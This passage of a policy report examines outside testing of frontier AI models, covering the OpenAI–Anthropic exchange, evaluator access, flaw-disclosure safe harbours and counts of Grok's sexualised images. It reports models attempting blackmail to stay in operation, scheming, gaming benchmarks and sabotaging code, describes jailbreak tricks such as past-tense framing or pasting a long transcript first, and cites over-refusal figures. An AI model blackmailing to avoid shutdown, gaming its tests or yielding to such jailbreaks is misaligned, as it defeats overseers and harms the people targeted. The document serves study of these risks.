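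Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR or to give outside evaluators much narrower access. The first fear did not come true, as OpenAI announced new work with METR the following month. The second was closer to what happened, although nothing shows that the dismissals caused the limits on access. The dismissals may also make evaluators' interviews less useful, because employees who are unsure what they may say will say less. An approved list has one advantage here, because the people on it know they are allowed to talk.

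### Whether small teams can produce usable evidence

Embedded teams are very small compared with the companies they examine. One person carried out the March assessment at Anthropic, and fewer than three full-time staff produced the November report. Charnock and colleagues accept that few organisations are qualified to do this work and that it may take people away from testing models before release, but they expect growing demand to enlarge the field. METR's $71 million should help it grow, but even with funding, it will take time to find or train people who understand a frontier developer's systems and don't already work for one.

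Even a large team of evaluators might not reach a clear answer about a model's risks. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that developers do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify or falsify. There is also no settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. A model may do well on an alignment benchmark only because its training taught it to game the benchmark. If so, an evaluator with full access to the company's test results would have a lot of weak evidence.

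Apollo's approach is to build each assessment around specific safety claims by the developer, which evaluators then try to verify or falsify. Its work at OpenAI will examine four such claims, including that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. This claim is clear enough to test, but it is harder to support than to refute. A single confirmed attempt would refute it. To support it, Apollo would need to search a very large number of records with methods good enough to recognise an attempt, and know that the records were complete.

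On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported a warning from Nightingale researchers that OpenAI's limits on access could leave Apollo Research unable to reach a definitive finding. Apollo had said in September that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on a company's decisions. An inconclusive report could still be useful if it showed which missing records or interviews had prevented an answer, because OpenAI would then have to explain why it had withheld them.

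## Companies testing each other's models

A competitor is one of the few outsiders with the staff, computers and tests to examine a frontier model properly. It also has a commercial reason to find fault. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other had already released.

### The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models that then powered ChatGPT. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards that sit outside the models because these would have interfered with the tests, according to the account OpenAI (2025) published on 27 August. The refusal behaviour the models had learned in training remained in place. OpenAI queried Claude through Anthropic's public interface, so it had roughly the same access as a customer, but with some filters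 turned off.

OpenAI mainly measured whether the models followed their instructions, resisted jailbreaks (prompts worded to make a model break its rules), gave factual answers and behaved honestly under pressure.

| OpenAI's test | How it worked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a secret | A user tries to extract a password from the model's hidden instructions | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got a perfect score |
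| Jailbreaks | 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguised versions | Claude scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did clearly worse |
| Facts without web search | Questions about real people and other short factual questions | Claude refused as much as 70% of the time; o3 answered far more often, with more right answers and more false ones |
| Scheming | 13 staged tasks that tempt a model to cheat or lie, each run 100 times | o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least; o4-mini, and Opus 4 when it reasoned before answering, did worse |

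OpenAI's staff read many of the jailbreak answers and concluded that the automatic grader's mistakes explained most of the gap between Claude and OpenAI's reasoning models. In one case, a landlord who despised babies, weak old people and people with disabilities asked for something professional to tell tenants. Opus 4 replied with lawful ways to screen applicants, but the grader marked the answer as a failure. The clearer weakness was that both Claude models sometimes answered harmful questions when testers put them in the past tense, as though asking about history.

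Anthropic looked for a wider range of misbehaviour. According to an unofficial summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Claude-based agents generated thousands of simulated conversations. An investigator agent also probed each model 50 times, for about 100 turns each time. Anthropic added fictional scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone or leak documents.

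Anthropic found that o3 behaved better than its own Opus 4 on most measures. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did worse, and often helped with simulated requests about drug synthesis, bioweapons and terrorist attacks after little persuasion. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) gives the same ranking. Every model attempted blackmail to stay in operation when the scenario gave it a strong motive and a clear opportunity.

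OpenAI and Anthropic reached opposite conclusions about whose models refuse too much. OpenAI singled out Claude for declining so many factual questions. Anthropic found that o3 refused inappropriately most often, in about 4% of extreme edge cases, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. Both can be right, because OpenAI asked factual questions and Anthropic tested unusual situations. Either report alone shows only part of the problem.

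Neither company described a major fault that the other had missed. OpenAI recommended that Anthropic pay specific attention to Claude's refusals. It credited Anthropic with testing areas outside OpenAI's own priorities, such as whistleblowing and bizarre behaviour, but said that most of the weaknesses Anthropic found matched work it was already doing. It also said that GPT-5, which it had launched earlier in August, was much better on several of them. Anthropic had tested older models, so the exercise did not check that claim. Every model in the exercise was already public, so no result could have delayed a launch.

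Anthropic revoked the special access shortly after the tests in a dispute over terms of use, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. Such exchanges had not become standard practice by September 2026, when Elon Musk proposed them as an extra layer of safety testing. Companies can also study competitors' models without an exchange. Participants in Anthropic's Fellows programme wrote more than 300,000 scenarios that force a model to choose between competing principles, and compared models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud in experiments.

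### What a competitor can add, and why its verdict is hard to trust

AI companies can run some tests on each other's models that most outsiders cannot. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and alter, it retrained a copy to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. OpenAI asked outside assessors to review this work instead of repeating it, because few organisations apart from the major AI companies have the equipment and expertise. A competitor could have repeated it, and competitors also bring tests that the developer did not write. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, said such collaboration matters more now that AI has reached a "consequential" stage, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*.

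A company may judge a competitor's model too harshly, but it may equally be too lenient, because the competitor will test its model in turn. The 2025 reports show little sign of harshness. Anthropic ranked an OpenAI model above its own, and OpenAI blamed its own grader for much of Claude's lower score. This is to both companies' credit, but it is weaker evidence of how they would behave if a bad result could delay a competitor's launch.

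Even a fair-minded competitor can misjudge another company's models, because its tools suit its own. OpenAI's staff had found some of their trick conversations by attacking particular OpenAI models, then replayed them to Claude, so they may have missed weak points specific to Claude. Anthropic relied heavily on Claude to score its results, and most of its tests departed from OpenAI's advice on how to run OpenAI's models, which may have limited the reasoning models' performance. OpenAI warned readers against drawing sweeping conclusions. The exercise was useful for finding faults, but it could not reliably show which company's models were safer.

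### The industry's shared methods

Agreed methods would make results from different testers easier to compare. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published three weeks before the results of the exchange, sorts outside assessments by purpose.

The first purpose, confirmation, is to check the developer's own work. If Ferrant reported that Ferrant-3 had fallen just short of a dangerous score, an assessor might rerun the tests. It might also ask whether the practice networks require real attacking skill or only puzzle-solving, and whether the results justify Ferrant's decision to release the model. The second purpose, which the Forum calls robustness, is to test the developer's safety claims with different methods, as Anthropic did with OpenAI's models. The third is to supply expertise or staff that the developer lacks, such as a biologist to help design a test.

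Assessments done for these purposes give the public very different amounts of protection. The biologist is helping Ferrant do its own testing and may never be asked whether the model is safe. Yet Ferrant could truthfully announce a "third-party assessment" in all three cases.

The Forum lets the developer decide whether an outside assessment is appropriate, who does it, when, and how deep it goes. It says assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary". It even allows a developer's own employees to do some of the open-ended testing if they are independent enough of the teams responsible for the model. The Forum presents this as a description of current practice, not a standard. That is reasonable for a young field, but it means a company can follow the report closely and still avoid a difficult assessor. The Forum leaves rules for sharing findings, among other things, for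 later work.

OpenAI had such rules in its contracts and published excerpts in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, for accuracy as well as confidentiality. The excerpts treat the terms of the contract, and anything an assessor discovers by using an unreleased model, as OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, and no payment depends on the results. But OpenAI can withhold approval on grounds of accuracy, which gives it a say over whether findings it disputes are published. The embedded assessments of 2026 improved on this, at least for Apollo Research, whose findings OpenAI cannot remove merely because they are unfavourable.

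OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) is about the quality of the tests. Its main advice is that evaluators should state exactly what claim a test supports: that a model can do something at its best, that one model beats another under equal conditions, or that safeguards withstand a certain kind of attack. Each claim needs a different harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, tracks its work and lets it retry after a mistake.

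The harness and budget can greatly change a test's result. When the UK AI Security Institute raised models' token budget in a simulated cyberattack from 10 million to 100 million, performance rose by up to 59% and was still rising at the limit. A score from the smaller budget would have understated what a patient attacker could do.

OpenAI also wants evaluators to check whether scores measure what they appear to measure. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers excluded successes that the model had gained by exploiting flaws in the tests. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a high score might block its release. The model did not, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected a test of its alignment. Apollo published both findings,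 which helps readers judge how far to trust the good result.

This advice is sound, and some of it makes OpenAI's own models look more dangerous. But most of the duties fall on the evaluator. OpenAI still chooses whom to invite and how long they get, and evaluators see the model's reasoning when certain tests require it. The details that OpenAI wants in every report are "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". Neither the playbook nor the Forum's report requires a developer to delay a release after a bad result. OpenAI also does not say how outsiders should test for misalignment, the main subject of its exchange with Anthropic.

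### Competition law

Companies that want to cooperate more closely have to consider antitrust law, which in the United States forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for frontier companies to coordinate with the government's help, and Sam Altman supported more cooperation across the industry (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown*). On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

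Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety. Altman said that safety work could proceed without one. Instead of granting a waiver, regulators could issue guidance on what they are likely to challenge, but this would not stop private customers from suing, as the chatbot subscribers did.

The lawsuit is about slowing development, not joint testing. A slowdown could leave customers with fewer products or delay them, which is the kind of harm antitrust law exists to prevent. Two companies that test each other's public models and publish the results give customers more information without restricting anyone's sales. The 2025 exchange therefore looks fairly safe, and Altman's view is easier to defend for such testing than for a joint slowdown.

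The antitrust risk grows as testing becomes more useful. A company that tests a competitor's model before release learns what the competitor plans to release and perhaps when. If companies also agreed not to launch until the others were satisfied, each could veto the others' products, and a plaintiff could describe that as an agreement to restrict supply. Independent evaluators or a government institute could run the same tests without revealing one company's plans to another. Regulators' guidance would help most if it covered what competitors may share before a launch and whether they may agree in advance on what happens when a model fails.

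### Musk's proposal for peer review

At a conference in Los Angeles on 14 September 2026, Elon Musk suggested that xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four" leading Chinese companies should test each other's models before release. They might check whether a model helps with biological or nuclear weapons, or is deliberately deceptive. Musk said that companies now grade their own homework, and that under his plan "you would at least have competitors grading your homework", according to International Business Times' *AI's Biggest Companies Are Calling For A Slowdown* (2026).

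The basic argument is good, because eight or nine sets of tests should catch more problems than one set. Including Chinese companies would also answer the complaint that American firms bear the burden of caution alone. But Ruberry (2026) reports in *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs* that experts thought Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were unlikely to reach a sweeping AI agreement when they met the following week. The experts doubted a deal between governments, not peer review itself, and companies could in theory start with something smaller.

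American and Chinese companies would face practical difficulties in testing each other's models. Tests for help with weapons call for a helpful-only model, so a company would have to let a foreign competitor use an unreleased model with its protections removed. Keeping the model on the developer's own servers would prevent outright theft, but the competitor would still see the answers. American testers also could not share the classified knowledge behind some of these tests with Chinese companies. The exchange would be uneven too, because anyone can download and test some leading Chinese models after release, while the most capable American ones are closed.

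A first round could avoid much of this by covering only public models and tests for deception, which need no dangerous knowledge. That would be close to what OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, with more companies. But it would not catch problems before release, which was Musk's main reason for suggesting that companies test each other's models. Even in the full version, competitors could only warn about a problem, and the developer could launch anyway. *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that when Musk described an earlier form of the idea in July, he left room for the government to step in as a last resort.

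## Academic and independent researchers who test without a company's agreement

Many people who test frontier models have no agreement with the developer. They include university researchers, non-profit staff, artists and hobbyists, and they use the same public product or paid interface as any other customer. Unlike embedded evaluators, they choose their own questions and need nobody's approval to publish. But they see only what a customer sees, and the company can close their accounts.

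### What a researcher risks with an ordinary account

Developers' usage policies forbid customers from seeking harmful output, but testing safeguards usually requires it. To find out whether a model will explain how to make a weapon, for example, a researcher has to ask it to. The Federation of American Scientists points out that these policies therefore stop outsiders from testing for jailbreaks that threaten national security.

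Companies have enforced these rules against researchers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research. When Reid Southen, an artist and a co-author of the paper, tested whether Midjourney's image generator copied existing work, Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. The lost subscriptions can add up to hundreds of dollars. Midjourney also blocked bank cards and email addresses, which made it hard to start again.

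A ban can also end a researcher's other projects that depend on the same account. In informal conversations, Longpre and colleagues heard of researchers who chose milder tests for fear of a ban, or told only a few friends what they had found. These anecdotes come from people who went ahead with such work, so they leave out anyone the rules deterred altogether. However, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) thought that companies enforced their rules fairly rarely. Their paper, *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, surveyed six developers with support from the Mozilla Foundation.

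The legal danger is less clear. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who enters its computers without authorisation, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets it sue someone who breaks a technical lock on copyrighted work. Neither law obviously covers a person who types odd prompts into an account they pay for. Harrington and Vermeulen cite *Van Buren v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court held in 2021 that people authorised to use a database do not break the fraud act by using it for an improper purpose. On that reasoning, a jailbreak through a valid account is arguably only a breach of contract. But no court had settled the point for AI, so a doctoral student without a lawyer has good reason to be nervous. OpenAI had already accused the *New York Times* of hacking its model to gather evidence for a copyright case.

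Developers can also change a model, or the filters around it, halfway through a researcher's experiment. Harrington and Vermeulen found that most of the six developers were not open enough about such changes for others to repeat a study reliably. For example, OpenAI's and Google's image generators had at times added words to users' prompts to make pictures of people more diverse, so anyone measuring bias in those pictures was measuring the effect of the added words as well as the model.

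### One flaw from discovery to fix

Suppose a doctoral student named Ines is testing Ferrant-3, the invented model from earlier, through a paid account. The model refuses to explain how to take over a stranger's bank account, but if she first pastes in a long customer-service transcript, it explains how in 34 of 50 tries.

On the third day, Ferrant's monitoring software suspends her account because her prompts look just like a fraudster's. Her appeal takes three weeks. When she regains access, the trick works in only 12 of 50 tries. That drop is far too large to be chance, but she cannot tell whether Ferrant retrained the model, added a filter or restricted her account.

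She decides to report the flaw anyway and finds that Ferrant's security programme accepts reports of stolen data and broken logins but not jailbreaks. Such exclusions are common. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) found that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) all excluded jailbreaks from theirs, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address about a jailbreak that worked for many kinds of harmful request. The email included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

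Ferrant then offers Ines a place in a private programme that pays for jailbreaks, provided she signs a non-disclosure agreement. If she signs, she may never be able to describe the flaw in public, even after Ferrant fixes it. She has also found that the same trick works on two competitors' models, and the agreement does not clearly let her warn them. Without the agreement she can tell everyone, but she has to find and fill in each company's form. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

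Ferrant grades the flaw as minor, using criteria that Ines cannot see, and gives no date for a fix. Two months later, Ferrant blocks customer-service transcripts. Ines tries a long recipe instead, and the model explains the fraud again. Ferrant would have learned this earlier if it had asked her to check the fix.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may leave reports unanswered because they fear creating a record that would help someone prove negligence later. They have no direct evidence that this explains any particular silence, and outsiders could not tell deliberate silence from understaffing. They are also outside testers who would benefit from better reporting channels, although the unanswered email and the published exclusions do not depend on their opinion.

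### Proposals for a safe harbour and shared reports

A safe harbour would deal with the first part of Ines's problem. Longpre and colleagues asked developers to make two promises to researchers who act in good faith. The legal promise is not to sue them and to treat their testing as authorised. The technical promise is to try not to penalise their accounts, to review suspensions openly and to restore wrongly suspended accounts. An open letter from a wider group of researchers supported the request.

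In return, researchers would stay within the agreed systems, avoid other people's data, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed time, usually 90 days. Someone other than the company would need to be able to judge whether the researchers had acted in good faith. Anthropic and Meta had reserved that judgement for themselves, which made their existing promises worth much less to a researcher whose results embarrassed the company.

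A company's promise cannot protect anyone from criminal law, and producing some images is a crime whatever the purpose. Such a promise also would not oblige Ferrant to read Ines's report or act on it.

In 2025 Longpre and more than 30 other researchers argued that in-house evaluation was not enough. They proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, modelled on those in software security, with rules for good-faith testing, according to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*. Companies would give outsiders permission to probe their models and a way to disclose flaws publicly. Longpre described the existing situation as "a little bit of the Wild West", according to MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*.

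Some of the same people released a working version, FLARE-AI, in July 2026. A person reporting a flaw fills in six required fields and can add up to about 30. The software then suggests which developers, security bodies and public databases should receive the report. It does not accept child sexual abuse material and directs people who find such material to the authorities. At launch it delivered reports directly to only a few organisations, and Zhu and colleagues call it a demo. For now, it would mainly save Ines from writing the same report several times.

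Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would also grade each flaw, warn every affected company at once and set a deadline after which the finder could publish. The CERT Coordination Center has played a similar role in software security since 1988. It passes reports to vendors and publishes advisories after a fix. The precedent is encouraging, but an AI clearinghouse would hold working attacks on every major model, so a single theft could do great damage.

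### Companies' reasons for limits

Developers' main objection is that an attacker can pose as a researcher, since both send the same prompts. Monitoring sometimes catches real criminals, as when OpenAI and Microsoft detected a hacking group from its members' prompts. If anyone could avoid a ban by claiming to do research, attackers would make that claim too.

Longpre and colleagues answer that the protection would depend on conduct. An attacker who never reports the flaw, or who uses it to hurt someone, would lose the protection. This condition works well for lawsuits, which come after the conduct in question, but less well for account suspensions, because the model will already have answered a criminal's requests by the time the company learns that they weren't from a genuine researcher.

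One proposal is for trusted bodies, such as universities or the US government's National AI Research Resource, to approve researchers for accounts in advance. Each body would have its own access keys and be responsible for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers studying Meta's social media data. If no outside body approves researchers, a company could at least publish its criteria and offer a fair appeal.

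Privacy is a good reason to withhold records of real conversations, because people tell chatbots things they would not post in public. Harrington and Vermeulen accept this and suggest relying on vetted researchers, strict controls and users who volunteer their data. Companies also keep training data secret, partly to protect trade secrets and partly because disclosing it might expose them to lawsuits. The fear of lawsuits is understandable, but the public has little reason to respect it.

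Four of the six companies in the Mozilla-backed survey (OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Inflection) offered researchers cheaper access. Applicants had to describe their plans, and the companies chose which applicants to accept, so a company could turn down a project that threatened it commercially. Anthropic also donated credits through the National AI Research Resource, but not for research on model safety.

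Harrington and Vermeulen would have an independent body vet researchers, hand out subsidised access and arrange deeper access through a secure interface. They think the law might have to require companies to take part, and point to the European Union's Digital Services Act. Under that law, a very large online platform can refuse a vetted researcher only if it lacks the data or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information. An earlier proposal for a review board, by Percy Liang and others, would not solve the main problem, because the developer would still make the final decision on access.

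Vetting researchers makes sense for access to internal models and private data, but it is a poor substitute for a safe harbour for testing the public product, because many useful testers would fail it. Southen had no research institute to vouch for the Midjourney work, and European legal definitions of a researcher can exclude people at organisations that also campaign. A special research interface might also run a slightly different model from the one the public uses.

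### What companies and lawmakers have adopted

OpenAI responded to a draft of the 2024 proposal by extending its safe harbour to academic research on model safety, though the exact scope of the safe harbour remained unclear. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for good-faith AI research. Companies can adopt it instead of writing their own, but it protects researchers only when they test the systems of companies that have adopted it.

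According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks by August 2026. Both ran programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which researchers could join only if they were accepted and signed a non-disclosure agreement. Google argued that jailbreaks need long-term work across several disciplines and preferred to receive feedback through its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the feedback button and found no way to describe an attack method or to learn whether anyone had read the report.

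Anthropic's programme for reporting jailbreaks that enable cyberattacks is much more open, though it pays nothing. Anyone can submit without a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic set up the programme after the US government reportedly cut off access to Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak, days after launch. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others also published a shared scale for rating how serious such jailbreaks are.

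Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that outside pressure, rather than the size of the risk, explains why Anthropic treats cyberattacks and weapons differently, and the timing supports them. Another reason may be that a company can patch software after someone publishes an attack, but nobody can take back a published recipe for a pathogen. That would justify keeping the model's answers and the exact prompts secret, but not forbidding a researcher to say, after the fix, that a serious flaw had existed.

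Lawmakers have done less. In 2022 the US Justice Department said it would no longer charge people for good-faith security research, but this policy does not stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts. CyberScoop describes HackerOne's framework as an attempt to get industry to offer similar protection for AI research. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* compared AI safety research with security research and found that it had no comparable protection. In Europe, the recitals of the Cyber Resilience Act encourage governments not to prosecute security researchers but do not require this. In 2024 Harrington and Vermeulen found that policies in the EU, the UK and the US recognised the value of safety research but did not require companies to admit outside researchers.

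### Harms that mainly outsiders examine

Embedded evaluators and competitors have mostly looked for dangerous abilities and deception. Independent researchers do much of the work on more ordinary harms, such as stereotypes or poor service to people who speak less common languages. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers issued when they released models and 183 later sources. Outsiders produced 152 of the later sources on their own.

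The researchers scored each source from zero to three on seven subjects. A zero meant that the source reported no evaluation, and a one meant that it mentioned one vaguely, such as by saying that the company checks for bias. A two meant that it gave concrete results but explained little of the method, and a three meant that it gave enough detail for a reader to understand and interpret the test. Developers' reports averaged 0.72, and outsiders' evaluations averaged 2.62.

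That gap overstates how much more care outside researchers take than developers. The researchers found outside papers by searching for each subject, so a paper about bias would almost certainly describe a bias test in detail. A developer's report deals with the whole model, and it scored zero for each subject it left out. The scores also measure how fully a test was described, not how good the test was. Even so, people choosing a model often rely on the developer's report, which had almost no information on many subjects.

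The results for OpenAI's models show how the work divides. One outside source can count several times here if it tested several models.

| Subject | Average score, OpenAI's release reports | Average score, outside evaluations | Number of outside evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 1.47 | 2.8 | 103 |
| Sensitive or harmful content | 1.29 | 2.8 | 263 |
| Uneven performance between groups | 1.18 | 3.0 | 76 |
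| Privacy | 0.47 | 2.5 | 31 |
| Environmental cost | 0.29 | 2.6 | 12 |
| Financial cost | 0.24 | 1.0 | 33 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | 0.24 | None | 0 |

Outside researchers concentrate on what they can test by asking the model questions. The study found no outside evaluation of working conditions for the people who label OpenAI's data. Outsiders depend heavily on the company to disclose these conditions, but only about 12% of release reports across all companies mentioned such labour. Outside researchers can estimate a model's energy use, but they need the company to disclose how much computing it used and where.

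Some companies have left out information that they were clearly able to report earlier. Meta described its bias tests fully for its early Llama models but mentioned them only vaguely for Llama 4. Reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. The trend is uneven, however, since the average for all subjects rose from 0.28 to 0.66 between the second and third quarters of 2025.

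Interviews with developers' staff suggest why companies say little about bias and the environment. One interviewee said of bias that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". Another said companies stay silent about the environment because they don't want to look bad. Reuel and colleagues interviewed only a small group, so these remarks suggest possible motives but don't show how common they are. Harmful content got the most attention from both companies and outsiders, and one interviewee attributed this to companies' fear for their reputations.

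Outside researchers mostly test popular American and Chinese models, so models built for less widely spoken languages get little scrutiny from anyone.

### Checking companies' reports on chemical and biological tests

Researchers can also find weaknesses in a company's testing just by reading what the company publishes. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared three reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, a checklist of what readers need to know to judge a chemical or biological test. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three authors had helped write STREAM. It came out after the reports, so the companies were not knowingly ignoring it.

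Together, the three reports met 16 of the 23 criteria in full or in part, but no single test met nearly that many. The best-described test in the o3 report met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, and the best-described one in the Gemini report met 5 of 19.

Some of the missing details change what a result means. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not whether it was dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and came close on the rest. One of these comparisons favors the model, because the experts took a harder version of the test.

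OpenAI's report gave o3 and its predecessor o1 the same score, 59%, on a test of troubleshooting in virology, using a version with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran a harder version in which the model had to pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%, an improvement the easier version had not shown. OpenAI was not concealing the improvement, since it had stated which version it used and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method. But few readers could have known that the choice of version mattered.

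None of the three reports met the remaining seven criteria. They included no sample question, no full account of how testers tried to get the model's best performance, and no clear statement of what result would have changed the company's conclusion. Companies may fear that such details would help attackers. Reed and colleagues suggest blacking out the sensitive part of a sample question, such as the name of a pathogen, and showing the full method to an independent party who can confirm it was sound.

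## Civil-society groups that test products and grade companies

Campaign groups and other non-profits usually take their findings to the public and to regulators, whereas a researcher who reports a flaw privately depends on the company to read the report. Some groups test a product and publish what it did. Others grade the company that made it, mostly from its own documents and its answers to a questionnaire. Elon Musk's xAI faced both kinds of scrutiny in 2026.

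### Counting Grok's images

xAI's chatbot, Grok, has its own website and app. It also has an account on X, the social network formerly called Twitter, which is under the same ownership. Anyone on X could reply to a post, tag Grok and ask it to alter the picture, and the result appeared in public. During December 2025 more and more users asked it to undress the people in photographs. They didn't need a jailbreak, because Grok complied with plain requests.

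AI Forensics, a European non-profit, published the first large analysis, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), on 5 January 2026. The group collected 20,000 images that Grok had posted on X between 25 December and 1 January, without filtering them by content. It then used Google's Gemini model to classify each image by whether it showed a person, how old the person looked and whether they wore "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini. By this count, 53% of the images showed someone in minimal attire, and about four in five of those people looked like women. A manual check of 100 images gave similar proportions.

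Gemini classified 2% of the images, about 400, as showing someone aged 18 or under. Bouchaud reviewed these by hand and found 30 showing girls or young women in minimal attire.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British-American campaign group, estimated how many sexualised images Grok posted publicly on X from 29 December to 8 January. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from the more than 4.6 million images that Grok posted there in that period. An AI tool classified the sample and people reviewed its work, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). CCDH counted 12,995 sexualised images, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports, and 101 of the sampled images were sexualised and appeared to show children. From these counts, CCDH's *Grok floods X with sexualized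 images of women and children* (2026) estimated a total of 3 million sexualised images, including 23,000 of children.

Each image in the sample represents about 230 on X, so 101 images become roughly 23,000. A random sample of that size could easily have contained 20 more or 20 fewer such images by chance, giving a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. The 3 million figure is much more precise, with a margin of only about 1%, because it is based on thousands of images.

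However, the main source of doubt is how reviewers classified the images, rather than chance. They had to decide what counts as sexualised and who looks like a child, and age is hard to judge when the photograph shows a teenager and has been altered. If reviewers had misjudged the age in 20 of the 101 images, the estimate would fall by about 4,600. Scaling up AI Forensics' 30 images in the same way would have given only about 7,000. That gap is wider than chance would explain, but neither figure disproves the other because the two groups covered different days and counted different things.

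The New York Times (2026) ran its own count as well. The three compare as follows.

| | Images examined | Dates | How they classified images | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 20,000 | 25 December to 1 January | Gemini, with manual checks | 53% showed someone in minimal attire |
| CCDH | 20,000, chosen at random | 29 December to 8 January | AI tool and manual review | 65% sexualised; about 3 million in 11 days |
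| The New York Times | 525,000 | 1 to 7 January | Two AI models, with manual checks on a selection | At least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days |

Three separate analyses found that Grok was producing such images on a huge scale. The number of images of children is much less certain, but people have repeated it with the fewest qualifications. In December 2026, Vergnolle wrote in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that Grok had generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. CCDH had given an estimate, not a minimum, and had counted sexualised images, which may not meet a country's legal definition of abuse material. AI Forensics explicitly said that it was not making a legal assessment.

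### What X and xAI changed

On 9 January, X limited Grok's image tool to paying subscribers. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that verified users had made 22% of the images before this change and nearly all of them afterwards. The group complained that X made money from the restriction instead of removing the capability.

X's second change, announced on 15 January, had a larger effect. It was meant to stop people from using Grok's account to make intimate images. AI Forensics had taken a new sample on 13 and 14 January, before the announcement, and found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10%. This is good evidence from outside the company that X had put some safeguards in place.

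The safeguards did not cover Grok's own website and app, where users could make far more explicit material, including full nudity. AI Forensics examined about 2,000 users' conversations with Grok there and found that most of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. Some of it seemed to involve minors.

Later tests suggest the problem continued. In June, Hutchinson reported in *X's Grok chatbot is still generating fake nude images* (2026) that researchers could still produce fake nudes despite xAI's claim to have dealt with misuse. In September, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found that Grok was still generating banned content, according to *X continues to host CSAM content* (Hutchinson, 2026).

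CCDH published its estimate on 22 January, a week after X's announcement, so it cannot have prompted the January changes. AI Forensics' first report might have contributed, but X was also under pressure from the press and several governments that week.

### How regulators used the evidence

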